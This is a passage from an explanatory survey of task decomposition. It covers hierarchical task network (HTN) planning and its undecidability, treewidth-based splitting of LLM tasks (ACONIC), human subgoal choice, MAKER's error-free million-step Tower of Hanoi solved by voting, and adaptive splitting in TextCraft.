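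Suppose the traveller has $250, the flight costs $220, a taxi costs $50 and the bus costs $5. She can afford the flight or the taxi, but not both, so the planner has to go back and choose the bus. Erol and colleagues note that practical HTN planners often include extra functions, called critics, to catch problems like exceeding a limited resource before the plan is complete.

HTN planning can also handle the three-block problem. Erol and colleagues' method for putting one block on another has three subtasks: clear the first block, clear the second, and move the first onto the second. It also requires both blocks to stay clear until the move. The planner can interleave the subtasks of different compound tasks, so it can clear A, put B on C, and then move A.

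An HTN planner accepts only sequences of actions that it can build from its methods, while STRIPS would accept any sequence that reaches the goal. Nobody wrote a method for taking the train, so this HTN planner will never propose one, even if the train is cheapest. People therefore have to think beforehand of every good way to split a task.

### When no program can tell whether a plan exists

Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can determine in finite time whether any given HTN problem has a solution. A systematic search will eventually find a plan if there is one, but otherwise it may run forever, and in general the user cannot tell whether to keep waiting.

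This is surprising because the world in these problems has only finitely many states. That is enough for a planner like STRIPS to always find a plan or establish that none exists. It never needs to visit the same state twice, since it could cut the steps between the two visits, so it has only finitely many plans to check. An HTN planner can't rule out plans that repeat a state, because the task may require the steps in between. A round trip, for example, ends in the state where it began, and cutting those steps would remove the trip itself.

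Recursion makes the number of possible plans infinite. A method is recursive if the task it splits turns up again among the subtasks, directly or further down. Suppose a compound task *S* has two methods:

- *S* → *a*, *S*, *b*
- *S* → *a*, *b*

The planner can use the first method any number of times before it ends with the second, so it can produce *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on, where each letter stands for a primitive task. Methods like these work like the rules of a grammar, which build sentences out of words.

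In the proof, Erol and colleagues turn each of two such grammars into a compound task with its own methods. They add conditions that make the two tasks alternate, so that each action from the first is followed by the matching action from the second. A complete plan then exists only if the two grammars can produce the same string. Mathematicians already knew that no program can decide this for every pair of grammars, so no program can decide, for every HTN problem, whether it has a plan.

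The argument needs recursion so that there are infinitely many strings to compare, and interleaving so that the planner can match them letter by letter. Erol and colleagues found several restrictions that make the problem decidable. The table gives the difficulty for problems without variables, where every task names its places and objects instead of leaving blanks like the X and Y in "drive from X to Y".

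| Restriction | Why it helps | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| No recursion | The tree has a maximum depth | Decidable |
| All subtasks in a fixed order | The planner finishes one task before it starts the next | At most exponential time |
| At most one compound task in each list, at a fixed place in the order | The planner keeps track of a single unfinished task | A modest amount of memory, but possibly a very long time |
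| No compound tasks | Only scheduling is left | NP-complete, or fast if the order is fixed too |

Manufacturing is a natural case without recursion, because a factory builds components and then assembles them into a product that is not a component of itself. Recursion is also manageable when the order is fixed, as in the usual solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs.

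It is not always obvious which restrictions keep a planning problem decidable. Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems*, call interleaving the main cause of undecidability. They start from problems in which every list of tasks has at most one compound task, and that task comes last. The problem stays decidable if each method may put its compound task either first or last. It also stays decidable if the planner may instead start with several compound tasks. Allowing both changes makes the problem undecidable.

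Another way to restore decidability is to let the planner add actions that no method calls for, as Geier and Bercher showed in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (2011). But then the methods no longer keep unwanted actions out of a plan, so the traveller without a driver's licence might get a plan that includes driving lessons.

The result concerns what a single program can guarantee for every problem, including problems that nobody would meet in practice, so an ordinary trip to New York can still be easy to plan. But it shows that planning can be difficult because of how subtasks interact, as well as how many there are. A planner should therefore benefit from dividing a task into pieces that interact as little as possible.

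### Cutting where the constraints are weakest

*An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACONIC, a way to look for such divisions. ACONIC turns a task into a constraint problem, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and constraints on which values can go together.

They illustrate this with an agent that has to schedule two meetings for Alice, one with Bob and one with Charlie. Alice and Charlie are free in both the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. If the agent schedules Charlie first and picks the afternoon, it has to undo that choice to fit Bob in, just as it would have to undo a completed subgoal in the three-block problem.

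ACONIC draws a graph with a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. It sorts the variables into overlapping groups, called bags, and connects them in a tree. Every constraint must fit inside at least one bag, and the bags that contain a given variable must be connected within the tree. If the agent solves every bag and assigns shared variables the same values in neighbouring bags, the partial solutions combine into a solution to the whole problem.

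Small bags are better because the agent has less to consider at once. ACONIC therefore looks for the division whose largest bag is as small as possible. The size of that bag, minus one, is the graph's treewidth:

tw(*G*) = min over all divisions (size of the largest bag) − 1

Suppose five variables form a chain, and each has a constraint only with the next. Four bags of two variables cover all the constraints, so the treewidth is 1, and it would still be 1 for a chain of a thousand. If each of the five has a constraint with every other, they all have to go into one bag. The treewidth is then 4, and there is no useful way to divide the problem. Programmers who divide software into modules similarly try to keep most of the dependencies inside a module.

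ACONIC measures a task's complexity by its treewidth and number of bags. In tests on logic puzzles, agents could handle more bags when the treewidth was low.

These puzzles came from SAT-Bench, a set of stories with hidden logical conditions. The agent had to label statements true or false so that every condition held. In the baseline, it saw all the conditions in every round, while with ACONIC it saw only those in the bag where something was currently wrong. This raised the share of solved puzzles from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B.

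Much of the gain for Llama did not require a constraint graph. A method called Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes several next steps and continues with the most promising ones, reached 34.8%. ACONIC's clearer advantage is its cost, which Zhou and colleagues measured on a smaller sample of puzzles:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21.95% | 24,179 |
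| Divide and conquer | 21.95% | 129,201 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 26.82% | 209,976 |
| ACONIC | 29.27% | 19,247 |

These percentages would fit a sample of only 41 puzzles, in which case ACONIC solved one more than Tree of Thoughts. The difference in token use is much larger. Ordinary divide and conquer, which splits a puzzle into separate sub-questions, used more than five times as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning and solved no more puzzles. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the many dependencies between the variables, which the split ignores.

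ACONIC was also tested on Spider, a benchmark in which a model turns questions about a database into code. A question about singers and concerts, for example, may need a third, unmentioned table that records who sang where. ACONIC gave the agent a few connected tables at a time, and another agent merged the resulting pieces of code. ACONIC's accuracy was 56.09%, compared with 50.68% for Tree of Thoughts.

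It is unclear how much of these gains comes from dividing the task in the right place. ACONIC also gives the agent less to read, and on Spider it first removes irrelevant tables. A comparison with equally small groups chosen at random would help separate the two effects, but Zhou and colleagues do not report one. Both models date from 2024, and a stronger model may need less help with puzzles of this size.

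The tests also left out the difficult step of working out how the parts of a problem are connected, because SAT-Bench supplies the logical formula behind each story and Spider supplies the links between the tables. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary constraint solver, given the formulas, could solve the SAT-Bench puzzles directly. They present ACONIC as a study of what makes tasks hard for language models, not as a general system for dividing tasks.

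According to the ACONIC paper, the method will probably have trouble with tasks that nobody can write down completely as constraints, because the request is ambiguous, the context is vague, or the effects of the agent's actions are hard to see. Making money has all three problems. An agent could use ACONIC to divide a fixed budget among known products once it has the prices and limits. But Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, did not start with a list of what its customers would pay or which contracts were illegal. If the agent does not know about a constraint, the graph has no line for it, so ACONIC may separate two subtasks that depend on each other.

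## How people choose subgoals

People planning a journey often pick a place to pass through, then plan the route to it and the route from it separately. This can save a lot of work. Suppose a route takes ten steps, with three choices at each step. A planner that searches blindly may have to look at 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. If it knows where the route will be after five steps, it can search for each half separately and look at only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 paths, less than 1% as many.

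A badly placed midpoint saves less, and it can make the route longer:

| Place to pass through | Steps in the route | Paths to search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 59,049 |
| On the route, halfway | 10 | 486 |
| On the route, one step from the start | 10 | 19,686 |
| Off the route, 8 steps from each end | 16 | 13,122 |
| Off the route, 10 steps from each end | 20 | 118,098 |

The last place doubles both the amount of search and the length of the route. The 16-step detour requires less thinking than having no subgoal but makes the walk six steps longer. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives an everyday example of such a compromise. Someone has to get from work to the post office, a trip he rarely makes. He knows how to reach the café where he stops every morning, and the way from there to the post office is easier to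 work out, so he plans to go via the café even if a quicker route exists.

### Good routes and cheap planning

Correa and colleagues propose that people choose subgoals by weighing the quality of their routes against the effort of finding them. Their theory starts with a single stretch, from a place *s* to a subgoal *z*. The reward for this stretch is

*R*(*s*, *z*) = −(expected length of the path) − (expected time spent finding it)

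These are expected values because a search that tries options in random order can take a different amount of time and find a different path on each attempt.

The planner then joins stretches together. Let *g* be the final goal and *Z* the set of places that the planner may use as subgoals. The value of the best plan from *s* is

*V*(*s*) = max over *z* in *Z* ∪ {*g*} of [*R*(*s*, *z*) + *V*(*z*)], with *V*(*g*) = 0

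The planner picks the next place to maximize the reward for getting there plus the value of the best plan from there on. It can also pick *g* itself, which means planning the rest of the way without another subgoal.

In the ten-step example, suppose that walking one step and considering one path each lower a plan's value by one. The plan without a subgoal has a value of −59,059, the plan with the 16-step detour −13,138, and the plan with the halfway point as its subgoal −496. The detour is better than having no subgoal unless walking a step lowers the value by more than about 7,650 times as much as considering a path does.

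People don't choose a new set of subgoals for every trip, so the theory rates a set by its average value:

*W*(*Z*) = Σ *p*(*s*, *g*) × *V*(*s*)

Here *p*(*s*, *g*) is the probability that the next trip goes from *s* to *g*, the sum covers all trips, and *V*(*s*) is the value for that goal and that set. The best set is the *Z* with the highest *W*(*Z*). *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the theory, gives the example of a downtown train station. The station is a good subgoal because it lies near many efficient routes, while a friend's home across town helps only with visiting that friend.

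How much a subgoal helps also depends on how the planner searches. In one of their grids, a good subgoal cut the number of squares a blind search visited from 49 to 26. The reduction is smaller than in the ten-step example because the search never visits the same square twice. A planner that moves at random does worse with a subgoal, because it would often have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal first.

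### An experiment with thirty maps

Earlier experiments found that people favour bottleneck states, places that connect otherwise separate parts of a map, like the only bridge between two halves of a town. Solway and colleagues (2014) asked people where a bus stop would be most useful for making deliveries, and they overwhelmingly chose bottlenecks. When asked to name places along a route, people tended to name the bottleneck first.

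Maps with an obvious bottleneck are a poor test of competing theories, because nearly every theory predicts that people will choose the bottleneck as a subgoal. Correa and colleagues therefore used 30 maps with eight places each, drawn at random from the 1,676 that had enough long routes for their 2022 experiment. Many of these had no obvious bottleneck.

The experiment took place online, and 952 people in the United States completed it. The analysis includes the 806 who learned their map well enough to average no more than 175% of the necessary steps in the second half of their longer trips. Each participant saw one map, with the places shown as icons at random positions around a circle, so distances on the screen gave no information about the connections between places. During a trip, participants could see only the connections from their current location, but after every four trips they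 could study all of them.

Each participant made 60 trips. Half of them needed only one step, and the software chose these to even out the number of visits to each place. Otherwise, people who simply named the most familiar place might have looked as if they were choosing good subgoals. Correa and colleagues then asked three questions:

- **Waypoint:** participants planned a trip and chose a location they would visit along the way (ten trips).
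- **Subgoal:** for the same ten trips, they chose a location they would set as a subgoal, or clicked on the goal if they would set none.
- **Teleport:** they chose one location for instant teleportation.

The table compares eight accounts of how people choose subgoals. Each number shows how much better an account predicted the answers than random choice did, so higher is better within each column.

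| Account | Subgoal | Waypoint | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose places that lie on many shortest routes (betweenness) | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, trying short routes first, then longer ones | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, exploring outward and visiting each place once | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Divide the map so that good routes have a short description | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
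| Divide the map into densely connected groups | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Choose places with many connections | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| Cut the map in two where it is weakly connected | 1,504 | 1,236 | 1 |
| Planning cost, wandering at random | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

The planning-cost theory predicted participants' answers better than the rival theories about what subgoals are for, provided it assumed a suitable search method. It also predicted them better than the number of times participants had visited each place. But betweenness, a simple rule of thumb based on how much of a bottleneck a place is, did best on all three questions. It mostly favours the same places as the planning-cost theory but takes much less computation, so Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut. They admit that participants probably did not calculate betweenness itself, which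 requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places.

The experiment is better evidence about which places people name as subgoals than about how they plan. When several routes were equally short, participants' routes passed through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had chosen among those routes at random. The instructions also suggested that setting subgoals might help, so participants may have used more of them than they would have on their own.

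The theory also failed on the earlier bus-stop map, where people had clearly preferred bottlenecks. Correa and colleagues report that no subgoal reduced the computation needed for planning on that map. They suspect that placing a bus stop is a different kind of judgement from planning a trip.

### Finding the best subgoals is hard

The theory assumes the planner knows the map and the goal. Participants had learned their map before answering, and the waypoint and subgoal questions gave the start and end of the trip. But even with a complete map, finding the best subgoals can take more work than planning without them.

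*Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) studies a planner that uses value iteration. In each pass, the planner updates its estimate of how good every state is from the estimates for states one step away. Information about the goal therefore spreads one step per pass, and takes ten passes to reach a state ten steps away. To speed this up, the planner can store shortcuts, called point options, that each lead from one particular state to another and count as a single step. If the shortcuts lead to the goal, choosing them means choosing intermediate states from which the planner already knows the rest of the way.

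Jinnai and colleagues prove that two versions of this choice are NP-hard, even if every action has a certain outcome:

- finding the smallest set of shortcuts that lets the planner finish within a given number of passes
- finding the set of at most *k* shortcuts that lets it finish in the fewest passes.

The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is like finding the fewest radio masts that can serve all the villages in a region. Jinnai and colleagues build a map in which every village is three steps from the goal and each route first goes to a mast that serves the village. A shortcut from a mast to the goal brings all the villages it serves within two steps of the goal. Finding the fewest shortcuts that let the planner finish in two passes is the same as finding the fewest masts, a problem already known to be hard.

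Settling for a nearly optimal set of shortcuts helps only in some cases. If outcomes are certain, a fast method can keep the number of shortcuts to about log *n* times the minimum, where *n* is the size of the problem. No fast method can do much better unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If outcomes involve chance, the best guarantee a fast method can give is probably little better than that of storing every possible shortcut.

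Choosing subgoals one at a time can also fail, because the best single subgoal may not be part of the best pair. In one of Jinnai and colleagues' examples, two branches of a map join before the goal, and the farthest states are four steps away, so planning takes four passes. The best single shortcut starts at the junction and reduces the passes to three. Adding a second shortcut to that one doesn't reduce them further. But two shortcuts that start just before the junction, one on each branch, reduce the passes to two.

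These results concern the worst case for value iteration and this kind of shortcut, so they do not prove that people face an equally hard problem. In a small grid of four rooms, an exhaustive search found the best sets of up to four shortcuts within ten minutes. These shortcuts started close to the bottlenecks, which suggests that looking for bottlenecks is a good rule of thumb for planning. Jinnai and colleagues warn that their own approximate methods take more computation than solving the original problem. Reusing the shortcuts on many tasks could make up for the extra computation, but finding the best set for a range of tasks is also NP-hard.

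### Problems without a map

An agent told to make money has no map on which to look for bottlenecks. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, discusses problems of this kind. Simon, who helped create the General Problem Solver, calls a problem well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions:

1. There is a definite test for a solution and a mechanical way to apply it.
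2. The solver can represent the start, the goal and every state it might reach or consider in between.
3. It can represent every move it might make or consider.
4. It can represent everything it might learn about the problem.
5. If its actions affect the outside world, it can predict their effects with complete accuracy.
6. All this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

The eight-place maps meet these conditions, but designing a house meets hardly any of them. There is no definite test for a good house, and nobody can list every material and shape that an architect might consider. Architects also can't fully predict how a building will turn out. For example, nobody foresaw that the surface of New York's Seagram Building would change colour in the city's air.

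Simon argues that an architect designing a house draws on memory to turn the task into a series of manageable problems. "House" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, "structure" brings to mind utilities among other things, and "utilities" brings to mind a heating system. Thinking about heating brings up requirements, such as keeping the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. The architect now has a well-structured problem to work on. Solving it may remind him of something else, which changes the larger problem.

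With this approach, the architect may neglect how the parts affect each other. He may forget the reason for an earlier decision and undo it with a later one, much as a planner with three blocks can undo a finished subgoal. Simon recommends dividing the work into parts that are as self-contained as possible. He also quotes a description of how about fourteen departments contributed to the design of British navy battleships. Conflicts between their requirements generally surfaced late, and officials settled them at round-table conferences.

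Another risk is that a relevant requirement never comes to mind, as when Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost.

Simon concludes that ill-structured problems need no fundamentally new method, only ordinary problem solving combined with a large memory. This explains where subgoals can come from, but the memory has to contain the right ones and bring them up at the right time. (A later section describes language models that learn from practice when to split a task.)

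### How experts and novices approached Soviet farming

Schunn and Anderson, in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, describe a 1983 study that compared people with different kinds of knowledge. Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked participants to imagine that they were the head of the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture. Crop productivity had been low for several years, and they had to say how they would increase production. The four groups approached this differently:

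| Group | Working out what the problem was | Solutions proposed | Supporting arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union | Took a great deal of time | Few and abstract | Long |
| Political scientists with other specialities | Took a great deal of time | Few and abstract | Short |
| Chemists | Took little time | Many and more concrete | Short |
| Undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy | Took little time | Many and more concrete | Short |

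The political scientists started with a few abstract proposals, the broad branches of a task tree, while the chemists and undergraduates went almost straight to concrete ones, the leaves. A concrete proposal might be to send farms more fertiliser, for example. An abstract one, such as changing what farms gain from a good harvest, covers many possible measures and includes a guess about why harvests are poor.

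The difference seems to depend on two kinds of knowledge. Familiarity with political problems helped people work out what the problem was and propose broad solutions, even if they knew little about the Soviet Union. Only specialists on the country supported their proposals with long chains of argument. The chemists did no better than the undergraduates, despite their scientific training. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the same general skills but lacked the facts to apply them.

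Nobody could test the proposals, so the study doesn't establish that the specialists' plans would have produced more grain. Schraagen did measure quality in a 1993 study. He asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Professors from other areas of psychology worked as systematically as those who studied the senses. But specialists rated the sensory researchers' designs much higher, because the others' designs were logical but unlikely to work in practice. Dividing a problem sensibly therefore does not make up for missing knowledge of the subject.

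These studies do not explain how people find good questions. In Correa and colleagues' theory, a subgoal reduces the computation needed for planning, but the planner learns nothing new about the map from it. A minister of agriculture who has to find out what is wrong might ask whether crops are failing in the fields or rotting on the way to the shops, because more fertiliser won't help if they are rotting. The theory has no term for the value of such an answer, which a later section discusses.

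In Simon's account, a minister who has seen a similar case may recall the question from memory. But Simon gives no rule for choosing between several questions that come to mind at once, and no way to notice a question that memory doesn't supply. The Soviet specialists spent longer than the other groups working out what the problem was, and presumably asked themselves useful questions as they did so, but the comparison between the groups doesn't show how they decided what to ask.

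## A million-step puzzle with the division given in advance

An agent with a good task tree still has to carry out the subtasks at its leaves, and one mistake among thousands can spoil the result. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) studied execution separately from planning in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, made more than a million moves in a puzzle without an error. The researchers told it how to divide the puzzle into moves and how to choose each move, so the model never had to look for subgoals.

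### The Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Before the largest of *D* disks can move, the other *D* − 1 have to be on the spare peg. The largest then moves once, and the others move on top of it. If *M*(*D*) is the smallest number of moves for *D* disks, then

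*M*(*D*) = 2 × *M*(*D* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Each number is one less than a power of two, so *M*(*D*) = 2ᴰ − 1. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

This solution is a task tree that splits "move 20 disks" into three subtasks in a fixed order, which avoids conflicts like the one in the three-block problem. For an even number of disks, a player can make the same moves without the tree by following a simple procedure:

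- If the last move was not of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg along (from the third peg, it goes back to the first).
- If it was, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

Meyerson and colleagues cite earlier tests in which leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks (six take only 63 moves) but almost always failed with more.

### How errors accumulate

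If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets *s* steps in a row right with probability *p*ˢ. At 99% accuracy per step, that probability is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. To have a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, a model could average only about one error per 20 million moves.

Some models are more accurate than such examples assume. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that a fairly small model carried out MD5, a fixed procedure that computes a short fingerprint of some data, through 196 tool calls that depended on each other, and returned the correct fingerprint. With 99% accuracy per step, it would have had a 14% chance of success. Over a million steps, though, even an error rate of one in 10,000 makes success practically impossible.

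### One move per call

MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the rules, the procedure, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the new position, which MAKER passes to the next call. No call includes the text of earlier ones, so the context doesn't grow and old reasoning cannot confuse the model.

But a wrong position would carry over to every later call. MAKER therefore calls the model several times with the same question and accepts an answer only when it has *k* more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

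MAKER also discards answers that are too long or badly formatted. Meyerson and colleagues treat bad formatting as a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, whereas other programs often try to repair the formatting.

To see how much voting helps, suppose each call is right with probability *p* and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins after *w* wrong votes. It contains *w* + *k* right votes, so its probability is *p*ʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʷ. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ*p*ʷ. This is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times the original probability, whatever *w* is. A wrong decision is therefore ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times as likely as a right one, and since the two probabilities add up to 1,

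P(right decision) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

All *s* decisions have to be right, so the chance of a perfect run is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The table shows this chance for a million steps:

| Lead required (*k*) | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.999999 |

With *p* = 0.999, a lead of two leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong decision at each step, or an average of one error in a million steps. A lead of three lowers the average to one error in a thousand runs.

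### Why single moves keep the cost down

At this accuracy, each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times less likely. A lead of four is therefore enough for a billion steps, and a thousand times as many steps cost only about 1,300 times as much. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*. The cost is roughly *s* times the lead, so it grows like *s* ln *s*.

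Now suppose each call makes *m* moves. Two votes agree only if all *m* moves match, and the chance that a call gets them all right is *p*ᵐ. A call that makes a mistake often gives an answer that no other call repeats, so its vote is wasted. If *c* is the cost of generating one move, the expected total cost is about

*c* × *s* × *k* / (*p*ᵐ⁻¹ × (2*p* − 1))

The factor *p*ᵐ⁻¹ makes the cost grow exponentially with *m*. With *p* = 0.999 and the same lead, 1,000 moves per call cost 2.7 times as much as single moves, and 10,000 moves per call cost about 22,000 times as much. The true increase is probably larger because models become less reliable as their answers get longer.

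The argument is weaker for small groups of moves. Putting ten moves in each call raises the calculated cost by only 1%. The formula also leaves out the savings from sending the instructions once per call instead of once per move, so a few moves per call might have been cheaper than one.

### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the error rates of several models on a random sample of moves. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models, although o3-mini made fewer errors. A lead of three was enough for a projected 95% chance of success.

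The researchers set the length limit at 750 tokens and rejected any position that did not list all 20 disks exactly once. To study what the limit removed, they let answers in the first two rounds of voting run to 2,048 tokens. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers. In one of the longest answers, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three legal moves when there should have been only one according to the instructions, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

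So few answers were this long that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding answers helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so almost all the cost came from those three rounds.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Both competing answers moved disk 13 onto disk 14, as if disk 14, at the bottom of the third peg, were the top disk. They differed in how the new position was written, which split the votes for this wrong move.

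If every vote had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a race this long would almost never happen. Some moves are evidently much harder for the model than others, though the formula assumes they are equally hard. MAKER still succeeded because the right answer came up most often on every move.

### When most votes are wrong

If the model is wrong more than half the time and keeps giving the same wrong answer, voting lowers the chance of getting the right one. When a single call has a 40% chance of being right (*p* = 0.4), a vote that requires a lead of three has only a 23% chance.

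Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers have to swap sides on a row with one empty cell. Solving it takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave o4-mini the strategy and used one call per move, with the same voting rule and a lead of three. It solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers on each side, but only 16% with 12, which takes 168 moves. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time.

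The model usually chose the right move and then wrote down the new position incorrectly, for example by leaving out one checker in a long row of red ones. Numbering the checkers, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, might help. A check like MAKER's would also reject a board with a missing checker, but Pushkin and Abbé tested voting without such a check. They are unsure how well discarding answers would work against errors that a model makes consistently.

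Their own remedy gives the model more context when the votes on a move disagree. The model works out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and its predictions for the disputed move count as votes. This raised the success rate with 12 checkers a side from 16% to 56%, but increased the tokens used per attempt from 1.3 million to 5.6 million.

The smallest possible pieces are therefore not always the best. The difficult moves also differed between models, so a division that suits one model may not suit another.

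### Which tasks meet the conditions

MAKER works only if the procedure is already known, each step has one right answer, and the model gives that answer more often than any other. Everything the next step depends on must also fit in a short description. For the Tower of Hanoi, three lists of disks and the previous move are enough.

Running a vending machine doesn't meet most of these conditions. There is rarely one right next action, and the agent's description of its situation may be wrong. If MAKER included a false belief in every call, such as the belief in *Vending-Bench* that an order had arrived, all the votes would be based on the same mistake.

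Processing tax returns is a better fit, because the form already divides the work and many of the boxes have one right answer. But ordinary software can fill in many of those boxes without a language model. It can also solve the Tower of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, but they use the puzzle to test reliability.

According to *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026), software can take over a step when every object has a fixed name, the program can list all the objects, and every operation either works or fails cleanly. A database meets these conditions, but a photograph does not. Gowda tested this on written requests to edit 3D scenes. When models had to work out which parts of a scene a request referred to, the smallest got 5% right and the best 68%. When ordinary code did this instead, the score was 91% with eight of the nine models. The models still had to name unlabelled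 shapes, and they scored between 67% and 100% on that task, though it had only nine examples.

Voting is most useful for steps that have one right answer but are hard to program, such as finding the total on invoices with many different layouts. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply it to invoices, support tickets and contracts in *The Six Sigma Agent*. A planner writes the task tree, and several models vote on each piece. They report 3.4 errors per million actions, but this is weak evidence. They work for Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents, and 3.4 per million is exactly the target of Six Sigma, the manufacturing standard the system is named after. The figure also counts errors per action, so it would not include an action the planner left out.

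### Finding the division

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (carrying out a plan) from insight (which includes coming up with one). Their main experiment tests only execution, and they call finding the best division automatically an open question. Models asked for a strategy most often suggest the one that MAKER used, but this is weak evidence that they could find a good division for an unfamiliar task, because the Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with a published solution.

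The paper also reports an early experiment in which the model had to work out how to divide the task itself. In some calls, the model proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the answers. In others, it voted on the proposals. The system then split the simpler problems in the same way, down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

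Multiplication is a favourable case because the ways to split it are well known. A vote on how to make money could favour the most familiar idea. If most model calls leave out a question, the winning plan probably will too.

Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, criticise MAKER for assuming that someone already knows where each step begins and ends. They propose that a system should learn these boundaries, but in their own test, which again uses the Tower of Hanoi, they also supply the division by assigning each known move to a fixed place on a grid.

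Other researchers have made more progress on tasks where software can check the result. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) studies how to write programs that turn given inputs into given outputs. One model proposes intermediate results, and another writes a piece of code to reach each of them. Training the first model to copy reference divisions worked better when it was also trained on how well the second model did with its proposals. This kind of training needs a quick way to tell whether a division worked, which is available when the task is to write a short program but not when it is to run a business.

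## Crafting tasks: learning when to split

MAKER split the Tower of Hanoi into single moves because its designers already knew the procedure. An agent facing an unfamiliar task has to decide how far to split it. Subtasks that are too large cause failures, while splitting too finely adds needless work. Crafting games are useful for studying this choice because software can check immediately whether an agent has made an item.

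### A recipe tree

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextCraft, a text-only game that uses recipes from the video game Minecraft. The agent has to make a target item. It can craft an item from its ingredients, get an item that has no recipe, or check its inventory. At the start, the game lists all the recipes the agent needs, mixed with up to ten that it doesn't.

A beehive, for example, takes six planks and three honeycombs. Honeycombs have no recipe, so the agent can simply get them, but planks come from logs, and one log makes four. The tree looks like this:

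- Make a beehive (all of these)
  - Get 3 honeycombs
  - Make at least 6 oak planks (all of these)
    - Get 2 oak logs
    - Turn them into 8 planks
  - Combine 6 planks with the honeycombs

The beehive recipe accepts any kind of plank, so the agent has to pick one, such as oak, and find its recipe. Apart from that choice, the recipes determine the parts. The agent still has to choose how much to attempt at once. It could make the whole beehive, or treat the planks as a separate task with its own instructions.

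### Splitting only after a failure

ADaPT is both the title of the 2023 paper and the name of its method, which splits a task only when the agent has failed to do it directly. It uses a model as the executor, which acts, and a model as the planner, which splits. For each task, the program follows these steps:

1. If the task is below the maximum depth of the tree, report failure.
2. Let the executor attempt the task. It finishes by writing "task completed" or "task failed".
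3. If it failed, ask the planner for a short plan, usually of three to five subtasks. The planner also states whether all of them have to succeed or whether one is enough.
4. Apply the same steps to each subtask, one level further down, and combine the results.

Suppose the executor fails to make the beehive because it tries to use planks it doesn't have. The planner then makes "get planks" a subtask. In ADaPT, the planner splits that subtask again only if the executor can't fetch the logs and turn them into planks.

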